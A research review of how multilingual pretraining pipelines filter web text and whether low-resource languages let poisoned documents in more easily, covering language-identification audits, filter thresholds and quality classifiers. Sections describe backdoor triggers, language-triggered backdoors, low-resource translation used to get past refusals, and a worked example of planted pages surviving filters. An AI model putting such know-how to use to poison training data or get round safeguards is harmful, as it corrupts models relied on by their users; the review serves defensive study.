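# Low-resource languages as a weak point in filtering training data against poison

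## How web text in many languages is filtered, and what poisoning means

Large language models learn from text that developers copy in bulk from the public web. Much of this text is useless for training (menus, spam, hundreds of copies of the same press release), and there is far too much of it for people to read, so developers run it through a pipeline of automatic filters before training. Most of these filters were originally built for English. They work less well in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few tools or annotated datasets. The amount of text varies widely among these languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one pipeline for more than 1,000 languages and reports that earlier datasets held only limited text in Swahili and Telugu, which tens of millions of people speak. In the paper's own collection, 642 of the 1,868 combinations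 of language and script have 100 documents or fewer.

This unevenness matters for security because of poison, which is text that someone places in training data to change a model's behaviour. It raises the questions of whether poison in a low-resource language gets into the training data more easily than the same text would in English, and whether it then changes what the model does in English.

Poison in a low-resource language adds to the threat to English-speaking users only if it gets into the training data more easily than English poison and its effect spreads to English. Researchers call the spread of learned behaviour from one language to another cross-lingual transfer. If the effect stays in the language of the poison, only speakers of that language are at risk, which is a serious but separate problem. Even if the effect would spread, an attacker gains nothing by using another language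 unless the poison gets in more easily that way.

### From a web page to a training corpus

The language of a web page hardly matters in the first steps of collecting and filtering training data. For a page in Swahili to be included, a crawler first has to find it. Most open projects start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Penedo and colleagues used 96 snapshots, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. A blocklist then drops the addresses of known adult sites without looking at the text. An extraction program cuts each remaining page down to its main text, so anything it leaves out, such as a menu or an advertisement, cannot reach the model.

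Language identification (LID) is the automatic labelling of a text's language. The LID classifiers that run on billions of pages are small models that look at short sequences of characters, because larger neural models are too slow and expensive. Each returns a label and a confidence score. If the classifier has no label for a language, the pipeline either discards the text or files it under another language. FT176, a common choice, has 176 labels. Penedo and colleagues switched to GlotLID, which has 1,880, including some for pages that contain only noise. In their tests, GlotLID produced better training data than FT176 for high-resource languages and slightly worse data for low-resource ones, a loss they accepted in order to cover more languages.

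The confidence cut-off also has to vary, since a classifier is less sure of a language that has a close relative. After training small models on data with different cut-offs, Penedo and colleagues settled on a formula:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, Med(X) − σ(X)}}

X is the set of confidence scores for all pages with a given label, so the cut-off is one standard deviation below the median, restricted to between 0.3 and 0.9. Cut-offs above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian. The best cut-off for Swahili was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili.

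Rule-based filters come next. They measure features such as how often words repeat, how long the words are, and how many lines end in punctuation. One rule requires at least two stop words, the very common words of a language ("the" in English), because a page without them is probably not prose or not in that language. Nearly every rule needs a program that splits text into words, which is a problem for scripts that put no spaces between them. Where a language had no such program, Penedo and colleagues borrowed one from its closest relative. They drew up stop-word lists by counting words in Wikipedia and similar sources, but for some languages these sources contained so much English that English words ended up on the lists and needed special handling. They compared five ways of setting each language's numerical thresholds, based on its own statistics or on the English settings, and trained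 207 small models in nine languages to choose among them. They then checked the finished pipeline on five more languages. For every other language, the thresholds come from a formula that nobody has tested in that language.

Deduplication keeps one document from each cluster of near-identical copies. Apart from splitting text into words, it requires no knowledge of the language. Most pipelines run it last because it takes a lot of computation, though FineWeb2 runs it before the filtering rules.

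A pipeline may then apply a quality classifier, a model that scores documents so that developers can drop the low scorers. The classifier learns from examples, and the gap between languages is widest at this step. Two well-known classifiers, from the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM datasets, were built and evaluated only for English, as Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores educational value from 0 to 5, based on a language model's annotations, and the DCLM classifier separates instruction-like text from ordinary web pages. Later classifiers covered 17 languages, then 20, then more than 100, but most of this work still depended on good example texts in each language. Sabolčec and colleagues avoid that need by machine-translating about 5 million documents from 100 languages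 into English. The English classifiers score the translations, and a small network learns to predict those scores from the original text, so the text is still judged by English standards, applied through machine translation.

Toxicity filters remove hateful, sexual or abusive text with a wordlist or a trained classifier. They also need annotated examples, or at least someone who knows the insults in the language. Some pipelines skip this step. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an English corpus whose only protection against such text is the blocklist of addresses. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models from Switzerland trained on 1,811 languages. Its developers trained toxicity classifiers for Chinese, English and seven other European languages, but not for Swahili, and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each of the nine languages. The newer model in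 *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the same toxicity filters.

In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each corpus the model will see, without inspecting the text. They may upsample a small corpus, which means showing it to the model more often than its natural share of the data. The developers of Apertus instead kept the proportions between languages as they are on the web. For the 20 best-resourced languages other than English, they used a quality classifier to pick which documents to keep. For the remaining languages, they applied neither quality nor toxicity filters and reduced the data by random sampling. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), an index of the training data, reports that the first phase of training used the highest-scoring 33% of documents in the filtered languages and a 33% sample in the others. A bad document in a small language therefore had about a one in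 three chance of being included, whereas one in French had to outscore other French documents.

Penedo and colleagues report that pipelines experts designed by hand for one language sometimes outperform their own. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes such a pipeline for Hindi, with two LID passes in a row and a language model that rates each remaining document for educational quality and toxicity. But Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and nobody is going to build 1,800 such pipelines by hand.

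### English-only and multilingual pipelines

What happens to the Swahili page depends mainly on how the developers use the LID label. FineWeb keeps a document only if the classifier gives English a score of at least 0.65, which about 40% of the crawled documents receive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dolma 3, the training data of the English-language models in *Olmo 3* (2025), has a similar threshold and also requires two English stop words. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the predecessor of Dolma 3, concedes that a focus on English reinforces the assumption that English is the default language.

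An English-only pipeline drops the Swahili page at language identification (LID), so the quality of Swahili toxicity filters doesn't matter. The page stays in only if the classifier mistakes it for English, and even then it must pass the filters made for English. An attacker would therefore do worse writing in Swahili than in English.

A multilingual pipeline uses the language label to sort documents into a separate corpus for each language. FineWeb2 started with the 60% of documents that FineWeb had discarded and filtered each language's corpus with its own thresholds and wordlists. The weakness in low-resource languages is mainly a problem for multilingual pipelines, and sorting errors add to it. When a small language is related to a large one, pages in the large language can make up more than 90% of the small one's corpus. Penedo and colleagues responded with an extra filter that they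 didn't apply to English. In roughly a third of the languages, they removed documents that lacked any word typical of the language. Audits have since measured these sorting errors language by language.

The size of a corpus matters as well as how it is filtered. About three quarters of the language-script combinations in FineWeb2 have 1,000 documents or fewer. If a hundred planted pages got through the filters, they would make up around a tenth or more of such a corpus, but a negligible share of an English web corpus. Graf and colleagues suggest that poison may saturate lower-resource languages more easily for a similar reason, but they did not test this. They also caution that the major AI companies' crawlers may differ from the open ones in scope, frequency and filtering, and this caution applies to every pipeline described above.

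### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Poison can work without any hidden signal. Graf and colleagues trained small models on texts that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models then preferred the favoured name. A backdoor is a narrower effect, a behaviour learned from poison that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a language. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, recommend thinking of triggers as "a class of conditional patterns rather than a single string".

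In the usual formal statement, training on poisoned data looks for model parameters θ that minimise the sum of two errors:

E_clean[L(f(x; θ), y)] + E_poison[L(f(x′; θ), y′)]

In the first term, x is an ordinary input, y is the correct output, f(x; θ) is the model's output, and L measures the distance between the two outputs. In the second, x′ is an input with the trigger and y′ is the output the attacker wants. A model that does well on both terms behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor. The formula assumes pairs of inputs and outputs, as in the later stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model instead learns to predict the next word of each document, and the poison is one of those documents.

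The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A model that shows this behaviour on every input would also have a high ASR, so careful studies also report performance on clean inputs. To test whether poisoning in another language affects English, the relevant comparison is between the poisoned model's ASR on English inputs and that of a model trained without the poison.

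The two questions about filters and English concern poison written in a low-resource language, whatever its trigger. Other research on languages and attacks studies different situations, so its success rates do not carry over. In some of it, the language is the trigger. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor that responds to a particular sequence of languages within one input. *BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the language of the user's question the trigger and assumes a malicious model provider, who trains the model and has no web filter to pass. Both used widely spoken languages such as German. Other studies examine users who translate a harmful request into a low-resource language to get around a finished model's refusals. This exploits a gap in safety training and alters no training data. Li and colleagues leave prompt-only attacks out of their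 survey because no parameters change.

### The purpose of the filters

Developers built these filters to improve model performance. *DataComp-LM* (2024) classes language detection, rules, quality filtering, deduplication and data mixing as "performance-oriented" methods. Penedo and colleagues chose their filter settings by training small models on the filtered text and comparing test scores. A handful of poisoned documents would barely change those scores. Graf and colleagues note that standard filters are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections".

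*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested copies of three English filtering pipelines on real poison from Poison Fountain, a public web service that generates faulty text and code for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses and read a sample, in which 69.6% of the text documents had at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic. When they ran the text through the pipelines, C4 kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb 13.0% and DCLM 0.1%. But DCLM also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation and 1.2% of the web text that FineWeb had already approved, so its low figure doesn't show that it can recognize poison. Most of its removals came from a single formatting rule, which removed an even larger share of the real documentation. None of the pipelines removed a document because it was false.

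English filters don't detect poison either, which complicates the case that low-resource languages are a weak point. English filters measure the form of a text fairly well, while filters for low-resource languages measure it badly or don't exist. A bad filter also doesn't always let more text through. The Swahili cut-off, for example, removes most of the text it is applied to. In 70% of the FineWeb2 corpora, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, partly because so little else exists and partly because the language identification (LID) classifier was trained on such texts for many languages. A classifier trained this way might well reject a new page in everyday language, whether or not it is poisoned.

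A weak or absent filter is a reason to suspect that poison passes more easily in a low-resource language than in English. Confirming this would require running the same planted text through the same pipeline in both languages and comparing how much gets through.

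## Audits of language identification on web text

When language identification (LID) mislabels a page, every later filter applies rules set for another language. Since 2020, several groups have checked by hand how often the labels are right. They were looking for accidental errors in ordinary web text, so their results apply to poisoning only by inference.

### How the tools work

Most LID tools that developers run on web crawls follow the design of fastText, an open-source text classifier. FastText splits a text into words and character n-grams, which are short runs of letters such as "ess" or "tion". For each piece, it looks up a vector, or list of numbers, that it learned in training. It combines these into one vector for the whole text, and a final layer converts that vector into a score for every language on its list. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, call the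 design the de facto standard for large corpora because it is fast and works well in many languages.

Two fastText tools supply the labels in the largest open multilingual datasets. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, and the European project HPLT uses OpenLID, which recognises only about 200 languages and was trained only on permissively licensed text. Google's older tools, CLD2 and CLD3, cover fewer languages. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) timed the tools on one computer chip. CLD2 labelled about 43,700 text samples a second and GlotLID about 3,100. AfroLID, a tool for African languages that uses the Transformer architecture of large language models, labelled 66, though it would run faster on a graphics processor.

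Pages in languages without a label can pile up under a language that does have one, as can pages that aren't in any human language, such as program code or text with broken encoding. Fedorova and colleagues call such a language a "trash bin". In the HPLT 3.0 dataset, the trash bin was Ligurian, a Romance language of north-western Italy.

Another weakness is that classifiers for small languages rely heavily on the Bible as training text. It has a limited vocabulary, a formal style and none of the menus, usernames and spelling mistakes of a web page. A classifier that has seen a language only in scripture has no data for separating the features of the language from those of scripture. Wikipedia is another common source, but Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) found in *Language ID in the Wild* that its text in some languages was full of special characters and template-generated entries,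 many of them with census data. These skew the n-gram frequencies that a classifier learns. Test scores rarely reveal these problems because, for most small languages, the test text comes from the same sources as the training text.

### The base-rate problem

A language identification (LID) tool with an excellent test score can still produce a corpus made up mostly of pages in other languages, because most languages are rare on the web. Suppose a crawl contains 1 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in language L. An LID tool correctly labels 98% of those 10,000 and mislabels 0.01% of all the other pages as L. It returns 9,800 correct pages and about 100,000 incorrect ones, so its precision, the share of pages labeled L that are in L, is about 9%.

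Caswell and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Here x is the share of the crawl in L (0.00001 in the example), r is the recall (the share of pages in L that the tool finds), and f is the false positive rate (the share of all other pages that the tool wrongly labels L). When x is tiny, pages wrongly labeled L outnumber correctly labeled ones unless f is even smaller. To reach 90% precision in the example, the tool could make only about 1,100 mistakes, roughly one per million pages.

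A balanced test set hides this effect. On 10,000 pages in L and 10,000 other pages, the same tool would return 9,800 correct pages and 1 incorrect page, a precision of 99.99%. The error rate in the example is not unduly pessimistic. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID over 1,351 languages, using six test sets combined. At that rate, precision in the example would still be only 14%.

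The average also hides large differences between pairs of languages. English and Nigerian Pidgin look so alike in formal writing that a tool may mislabel a far higher share of English pages as Pidgin than of, say, Chinese pages, and the web has a huge number of English pages. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who evaluates an LID tool also publish its false positive rate, ideally measured against the web's major languages.

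### Two early audits

Caswell and colleagues at Google tried to build a corpus in 1,000 languages. They trained n-gram classifiers on up to 1,629 languages and reached a median F1 of 97.9% on test text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. They then ran a 224-language classifier with a similar score over about 100 billion documents. As a first clean-up, they kept a sentence only if its label matched the most common label in its document. For each of 17 languages, people fluent in that language or a closely related one judged a sample of at least 100 sentences from its corpus. In the median language, 5.5% of the sampled sentences were in the right language.

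The share of each corpus that was in the intended language varied widely. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, has its own script, and 98.8% of its corpus was Divehi. The figure for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which resembles Portuguese, was 0%. Having its own script didn't always help a language. Only 16% of the Cherokee corpus was Cherokee, partly because people use Cherokee letters to decorate text in other languages.

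Many of the errors had causes other than confusion between related languages. Garbled text from PDF files made up 90.8% of the Varhadi corpus. Half of the Oromo corpus was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the word's letter sequences are also very common in Oromo. Most of the Uyghur corpus was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the classifier had learned to recognise only in Cyrillic. The audit covered seventeen languages, too few to support a general estimate, and tested an internal tool from 2020. But it showed that a classifier can score in the high nineties on a test and still produce a corpus that is almost entirely wrong.

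In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited five public datasets that other researchers were already using. Fifty-one volunteers examined up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, where a corpus is one dataset's text in one language. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. They found no correct lines in 15 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87.

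Taken alone, the figure of 87 overstates LID's failures. Three of the five datasets consist of sentence pairs for training translation systems, where a pair also counted as incorrect if both languages were right but the translation was wrong. These three account for 67 of the 87 corpora. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain running text in one language at a time, which is closer to the pretraining data of a language model. Averaged with equal weight for every language, 87.2% of lines in OSCAR and 72.4% in mC4 were correct. In mC4, 16.0% were in the wrong language and 11.4% weren't language.

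When each corpus is weighted by its size, the share of correct lines rises to 98.7% for OSCAR and 92.7% for mC4. A developer who inspects a random sample of the whole dataset therefore sees mostly clean text in large languages. In mC4, larger corpora tended to be of higher quality (a rank correlation of 0.66), and some of the small ones were largely in another language. Much of the Shona text was Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The volunteers deliberately favoured the smallest corpora in each dataset, so even the equal-weight averages describe only the languages they chose.

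### Newer tools and newer data

The problem persists with newer tools than those in the two audits. FineWeb2 used GlotLID and a separate cut-off for each language, but some of its small corpora still consisted mostly of pages in a larger related language. Penedo and colleagues measured such errors by listing, for each language, words that are common in it and uncommon in others. They defined a corpus's contamination as the share of its documents that contain none of the listed words. Contamination was very low for most of the roughly 1,900 languages, but above 10% for about a third.

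These figures come from an automatic count of the corpora as they were before a last round of cleaning. Some of the word lists were too short and strict, particularly for English-based pidgins, so the count treated genuine documents as contamination. It may also have missed some contamination, since a page in the wrong language counts as clean if it contains one word from the list.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID, a test set of web text, to compare language identification tools on the kind of material they sort in practice. More than 80 volunteers, all native speakers and recruited mainly among language-technology researchers, marked the language of each line in documents from two Common Crawl snapshots and MADLAD-400, an existing web dataset. The test set has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, but they are very unevenly distributed, with 43,189 lines in Uzbek and only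 one in each of four varieties. Only 12.9% of the lines in the raw annotations had more than one annotator, but on those lines the annotators disagreed only 2.3% of the time, excluding stray English boilerplate.

The table gives each of the eight tools' average F1 on CommonLID, counting only the varieties the tool covers. For comparison, the last column gives their scores on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences, again only for covered languages.

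| Tool | Varieties covered, of 109 | F1 on CommonLID | F1 on FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 96.5 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 86.2 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 90.4 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 74 | 72.6 | 92.2 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 80.4 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 67.9 |

Every tool scores lower on the web text, by 5 to 28 points. The two test sets contain different languages, so the messiness of web text may not account for the whole gap. CLD2 has the best score on CommonLID and one of the smallest drops. This fits the idea that training text matters, because its developers trained it on web pages, but CLD2 also covers fewer of the difficult languages. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combined all their test sets and compared tools only on 76 shared languages, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7.

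They also tested large language models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored close to GlotLID on the 76 shared languages (91.8 against 93.5 on a smaller sample) but far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). Much of the test material for the smaller languages is Bible text, and GlotLID was trained on it, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary web pages. Such a model costs far too much to run on billions of pages.

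CommonLID has a selection bias, which Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. They could not ask volunteers to read random web pages until one turned up in a rare language, so they used existing LID tools to choose the documents. Annotators never saw pages that none of these tools recognised, so the scores are likely to be too favourable, at least as estimates of how much text in a language the tools would find on the open web. GlotLID and OpenLID were among the tools used to choose the documents, which may also skew the comparison. On the other hand, CommonLID makes the task harder by scoring the tools on single lines, many of them short and full of names, such as a list of football clubs in English that GlotLID labelled as Banjar, a language of Borneo. FineWeb2 and HPLT label whole documents, which give a classifier more text to work with. For both reasons, an F1 of 68.6 can't be converted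 into a contamination rate for any particular corpus.

### Remedies and what they cost

Wordlists are the simplest remedy. Caswell and colleagues tested two wordlist filters on their 17 corpora. The first removed a sentence if fewer than 20% of its words appeared in a dictionary-like list for the language, and it raised median precision from 5.5% to 52.5%. The second kept a sentence only if it contained at least one word distinctive of the language, and it reached 47.5%. A Transformer they trained on both the noisy crawl and clean text reached 71.2%.

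No method was best for every language. On Oromo, the distinctive-word filter reached 80% and the Transformer 33%. On Bhojpuri, a close relative of Hindi, the filter achieved nothing and the Transformer reached 83%. No method got above 16% on Swiss German or above zero on Guinea-Bissau Creole.

FineWeb2's extra filter for contaminated corpora uses lists of distinctive words. Because some lists were too strict, Penedo and colleagues restored some of the removed documents when the web address pointed to the language. They could not use their contamination measure to judge the result, because it relies on the same lists as the filter. In a manual audit of three lower-resource languages, precision rose by almost 30% for some of them. That is a substantial gain, but three languages are weak evidence for how well several hundred filters work.

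Stricter filtering also deletes genuine text. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a Transformer similar to the one Caswell and colleagues used and ran it on the noisiest corpora of CCAligned, one of the translation datasets. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. In Lingala, precision rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter removed half of the correct sentences and shrank the corpus from 22,000 sentences to 3,000. In Oromo, precision rose from 2% to 33%, but only 1,000 sentences remained, probably too few to train anything on.

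Caswell and colleagues saw the same trade-off in OSCAR. Speakers judged its 30 smallest corpora to be fairly clean, with a median precision of 89.3%, but the median corpus contained only about 40 sentences. OSCAR's language classifier was trained on unbalanced data, which tends to make a classifier less likely to assign rare labels, so it produced fewer false positives but missed more real text.

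Fedorova and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the list of labels. Human inspection of HPLT 3.0 had shown that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script, because OpenLID-v2 had a Serbian label only for Cyrillic. OpenLID-v3 adds labels for Latin-script Serbian and for text that isn't language, and it merges varieties that OpenLID-v2 often confused, such as eight Arabic dialects. It performs about as well as OpenLID-v2 and GlotLID on the standard broad tests, but differs from them on closely related languages. In a set of Twitter users from the western Balkans, its precision for Bosnian was 37%, against 17% for each of the other two, although only 21 of the users wrote Bosnian.

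They also combined OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID, accepting a label only when both tools agreed. On 4,744 samples of Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three regional languages of Italy, the pair reached a precision of 98.5%, against 97.6% for GlotLID alone. Recall fell from 75.2% to 69.0%, and requiring agreement removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On the Twitter data, the two tools never agreed on a Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian label, so the combination would have discarded all of those texts. HPLT still chose it for version 4.0 of its datasets because of its low false positive rate. This is a reasonable choice given the base-rate problem, but it leaves less Venetian text in the datasets.

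Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025), in *ConLID*, changed the training method so that a classifier would depend less on the subject matter of its training text. Ordinary training penalises wrong labels. ConLID adds a second penalty, which for each text i is

−log [ Σₚ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / ( Σₚ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(zᵢ·zₙ/τ) ) ]

where zᵢ is the vector for text i, p runs over other texts in the same language, n runs over texts in different languages, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the penalty reacts to differences. The penalty is small when the vector lies close to those of its own language and far from all others. With 2,099 languages and only 128 texts in each training step, most languages would have nothing to compare with, so the method also keeps the 2,048 most recent texts in memory. Without that memory there was no significant improvement.

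Foroutan and colleagues tested ConLID on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which were not in the training data. Average F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.0 for the 30 languages they class as low-resource, and by less than one point for the other 330. The gain was 5.4 points for languages with training text from varied sources, but only 1.9 points for those with only the Bible. They also tried a version that compared Bible verses in one language with Bible verses in others, which should have discouraged the classifier from relying on the features of scripture. It did slightly worse on this test than the simpler version. The test also used a legal declaration, which is very different from a web page.

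### From accidental noise to planted text

Even if 90% of a corpus labeled L is in other languages, that figure doesn't show how easy the corpus is to poison. Contamination reflects low precision, whereas the chance that a planted page written in L gets the correct label depends on recall. An LID tool is supposed to let such a page through, and a better tool would do so more reliably. The low scores on CommonLID add weight to the suspicion that LID is an obstacle to newly written text in a small language, whether malicious or legitimate.

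Noise could still help an attacker indirectly. A page that lands in the wrong corpus is filtered by rules that weren't designed for its language, and it may pass when its own language's filters would have removed it. FineWeb2 limits this risk for English, because it starts from the pages that FineWeb's English filter discarded. Mislabeled pages may also distort the rules. Penedo and colleagues derived their limits on repeated text from statistics of the crawled pages under each label, so the limits for a heavily contaminated corpus partly reflect another language. None of the audits measured how much harmful text gets in by either route.

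The case that noise hides planted text from reviewers is stronger. Developers had already trained a language model, mT5, on mC4, and most of the errors that Kreutzer and colleagues found in the five datasets had gone unreported until their audit. Their results also suggest that reviewing takes little time or language skill. Volunteers needed between two minutes and two hours for 100 lines, and on a subset of OSCAR, people who did not speak the language gave the same labels as proficient speakers 98% of the time. Such a review catches Spanish in a Japanese corpus or a page of broken code, but it would not catch fluent poison. The volunteers could flag a line as offensive or pornographic but not as false or manipulative, so a planted sentence in good Lingala would have counted as correct.

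None of these audits planted any text. Stricter filtering removes much genuine text, but it is unknown whether planted text would disappear at the same rate, although some translation experiments have since applied LID to poisoned sentence pairs. It is also unclear whether a cleaner corpus would be safer. Suppose an attacker adds 100 fluent pages in L to the crawl of 1 billion pages in the earlier example. The tool finds 98 of them, and they make up about 0.09% of the corpus, which also contains 100,000 pages wrongly labelled as L. A perfect wordlist filter would delete all the mislabelled pages but keep the 98 planted ones, raising their share to about 1%.

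## Tests of quality and toxicity filters outside English

A page with the right language label still has to pass the quality and toxicity filters. Experiments since 2025 suggest that quality filters carry over from English surprisingly well, at least to languages with plenty of text. There is much less evidence on toxicity filters, and most languages have no such filter to test.

### Adapting the rules

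The numerical limits in English rule-based filters don't suit every language. German words, for example, are longer on average than English ones, and Chinese words are shorter. Penedo and colleagues compared five ways of calculating new limits.

The simplest method keeps the English limit, and another scales it by the ratio of the two languages' medians. A method called 10Tail ignores English and cuts off the most extreme 10% of a reference text in the new language. Quantile removes the same fraction of text as in English, so if the English limit on word length removes 3% of English text, the German limit removes 3% of German text. MeanStd puts the limit as many standard deviations from the average as it is in English:

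t_L = μ_L + σ_L · (t_E − μ_E) / σ_E

Here t_E is the English limit, μ_E and σ_E are the mean and standard deviation of the feature in English text, and t_L, μ_L and σ_L are the same quantities in the other language.

Penedo and colleagues chose between the methods by training small models, each with 1.46 billion parameters, on 29 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) apiece. 10Tail worked best for FineWeb's rules, Quantile for the quality rules of an earlier English model called Gopher, and MeanStd for Gopher's rules against repetition. 10Tail and Quantile take their statistics from Wikipedia or, where a language has no Wikipedia, from the training text of GlotLID.

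Filtering raised scores in all nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Models trained on the finished dataset also did better than those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Filtering rules written for English can therefore work in other languages once someone adjusts the thresholds.

The evidence is weaker for smaller languages. Penedo and colleagues picked each method by its average rank across the nine languages, so a method could win while doing badly in one of them. In a language without a Wikipedia, the limits are based on GlotLID's training text, which is often just the Bible, so an ordinary web page may well fall outside them. Many of the smaller languages have corpora too small to train a model on, so this kind of experiment can't show whether the limits work well for them.

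### Quality classifiers that work across languages

A quality classifier learns from examples of text labeled good or bad, and most languages lack such examples. Researchers therefore use multilingual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on about 100 languages, turns each text into 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages, as with the English word "science" and the German "Wissenschaft". If the embeddings of good texts from all languages lie in the same region, a classifier can learn that region from English examples and then find good texts in French.

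Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Apple in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*. They trained a logistic regression classifier on embeddings of English text only. The good examples were instruction data and popular explanations from an online forum, and the bad ones were ordinary web pages. The classifier estimates the probability that a page is good and keeps the page if that probability is above a cut-off that lets through roughly 10% of pages. They applied it to French web text and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the result.

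Filtering with the classifier raised the average score on six French tests of common sense and general knowledge from 48.4% to 50.4% for RedPajama2, a lightly filtered web dataset, and from 51.6% to 54.2% for FineWeb2, a dataset already cleaned by rules. The classifier also did better than a fastText classifier trained on French translations of English examples. The method brought gains in German and Chinese too.

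The study mainly examined models trained on two languages at once. With text from mC4, a model trained on equal parts English and French scored 53.5% on the English tests, against 56.3% for an English-only model. Better text in both languages nearly closed this gap. When Seto and colleagues kept the English text the same and filtered only the French text more strictly, the English scores also rose. Text in one language can therefore affect a model's performance in another, although this result concerns general ability, not planted behaviour.

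None of the three languages is low-resource, and the experiment's design makes it hard to include one. Each model trained on about 200 billion tokens, so a filter that keeps 10% of the data must start with about 2 trillion, and few languages have that much.

### One classifier for a hundred languages

FineWeb2-HQ is a filtered version of FineWeb2 with a separate quality classifier for each of 20 languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single classifier, trained on pooled examples from more than 100 languages, could do as well. This classifier is a small network that takes XLM-RoBERTa embeddings as input. Its good training examples include exam questions, chat conversations and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and its bad ones are random pages from FineWeb2. To compare the classifiers,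 they trained models of 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of filtered text in each of four languages.

The table gives average benchmark scores in percent. Except in the last column, the classifiers kept 10% of the text in every language but Arabic, where they kept 56%. A dash means the comparison did not include that combination.

| Language | No classifier | Separate classifier | Pooled classifier | Pooled, harder bad examples | Pooled, 15% kept |
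|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| Chinese | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.4 | – | – |
| Arabic | – | 37.1 | 37.6 | – | – |

The pooled classifier beat the separate one in three languages and did slightly worse in French. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Training the classifier on a different random sample of examples shifted the average by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 in French, and Turki and colleagues advise caution about the Arabic result. The 1.2-point gain they report for French matches the difference between the pooled classifier at 15% and the separate classifier at 10%, so some of it may come from keeping more text rather than from pooling.

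A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages in almost the same order as the French classifier did (rank correlation 0.88). A model trained on the pages it selected scored 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for a model trained on the French classifier's selection, but the difference is within the range of chance. A classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other relatives of French agreed less with the French one (0.71). Turki and colleagues suspect that it learned grammatical patterns that don't fit French. The Nordic and Romance classifiers also used different sets of good examples, so their correlations aren't strictly comparable.

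Turki and colleagues claim that pooling matches or exceeds separate classifiers for low-resource languages, but Arabic is the only language they contrast with the high-resource ones. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxicity filters by researchers at Meta and two universities, counts about 58 million Arabic documents in FineWeb2, roughly 200 times as many as in Amharic. The pooled classifier also has training examples in much smaller languages, but their origin or number is a concern. Lao, Yiddish, Kazakh and 17 other languages each have exactly 3,572,365 examples from one collection, which suggests that these are translations of the same texts. Tibetan has only 1,999 examples in total, and Angika, a language of eastern India, has 57.

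Sabolčec and colleagues needed no examples in the other languages, because their classifiers learn from the scores that English classifiers give to machine translations. They tested the method on larger models and more languages. They trained the 1B models from scratch on English and the next 20 languages. The 3B and 8B models were trained on all languages, but these were existing models that received only 50 and 63 billion tokens of the filtered text, respectively, at the end of their training. The table gives average scores in percent.

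| Filter | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 38.5 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| FineWeb2-HQ (20 languages) | 40.9 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Pooled classifier of Turki and colleagues | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 41.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 40.9 | 45.3 | 53.4 |

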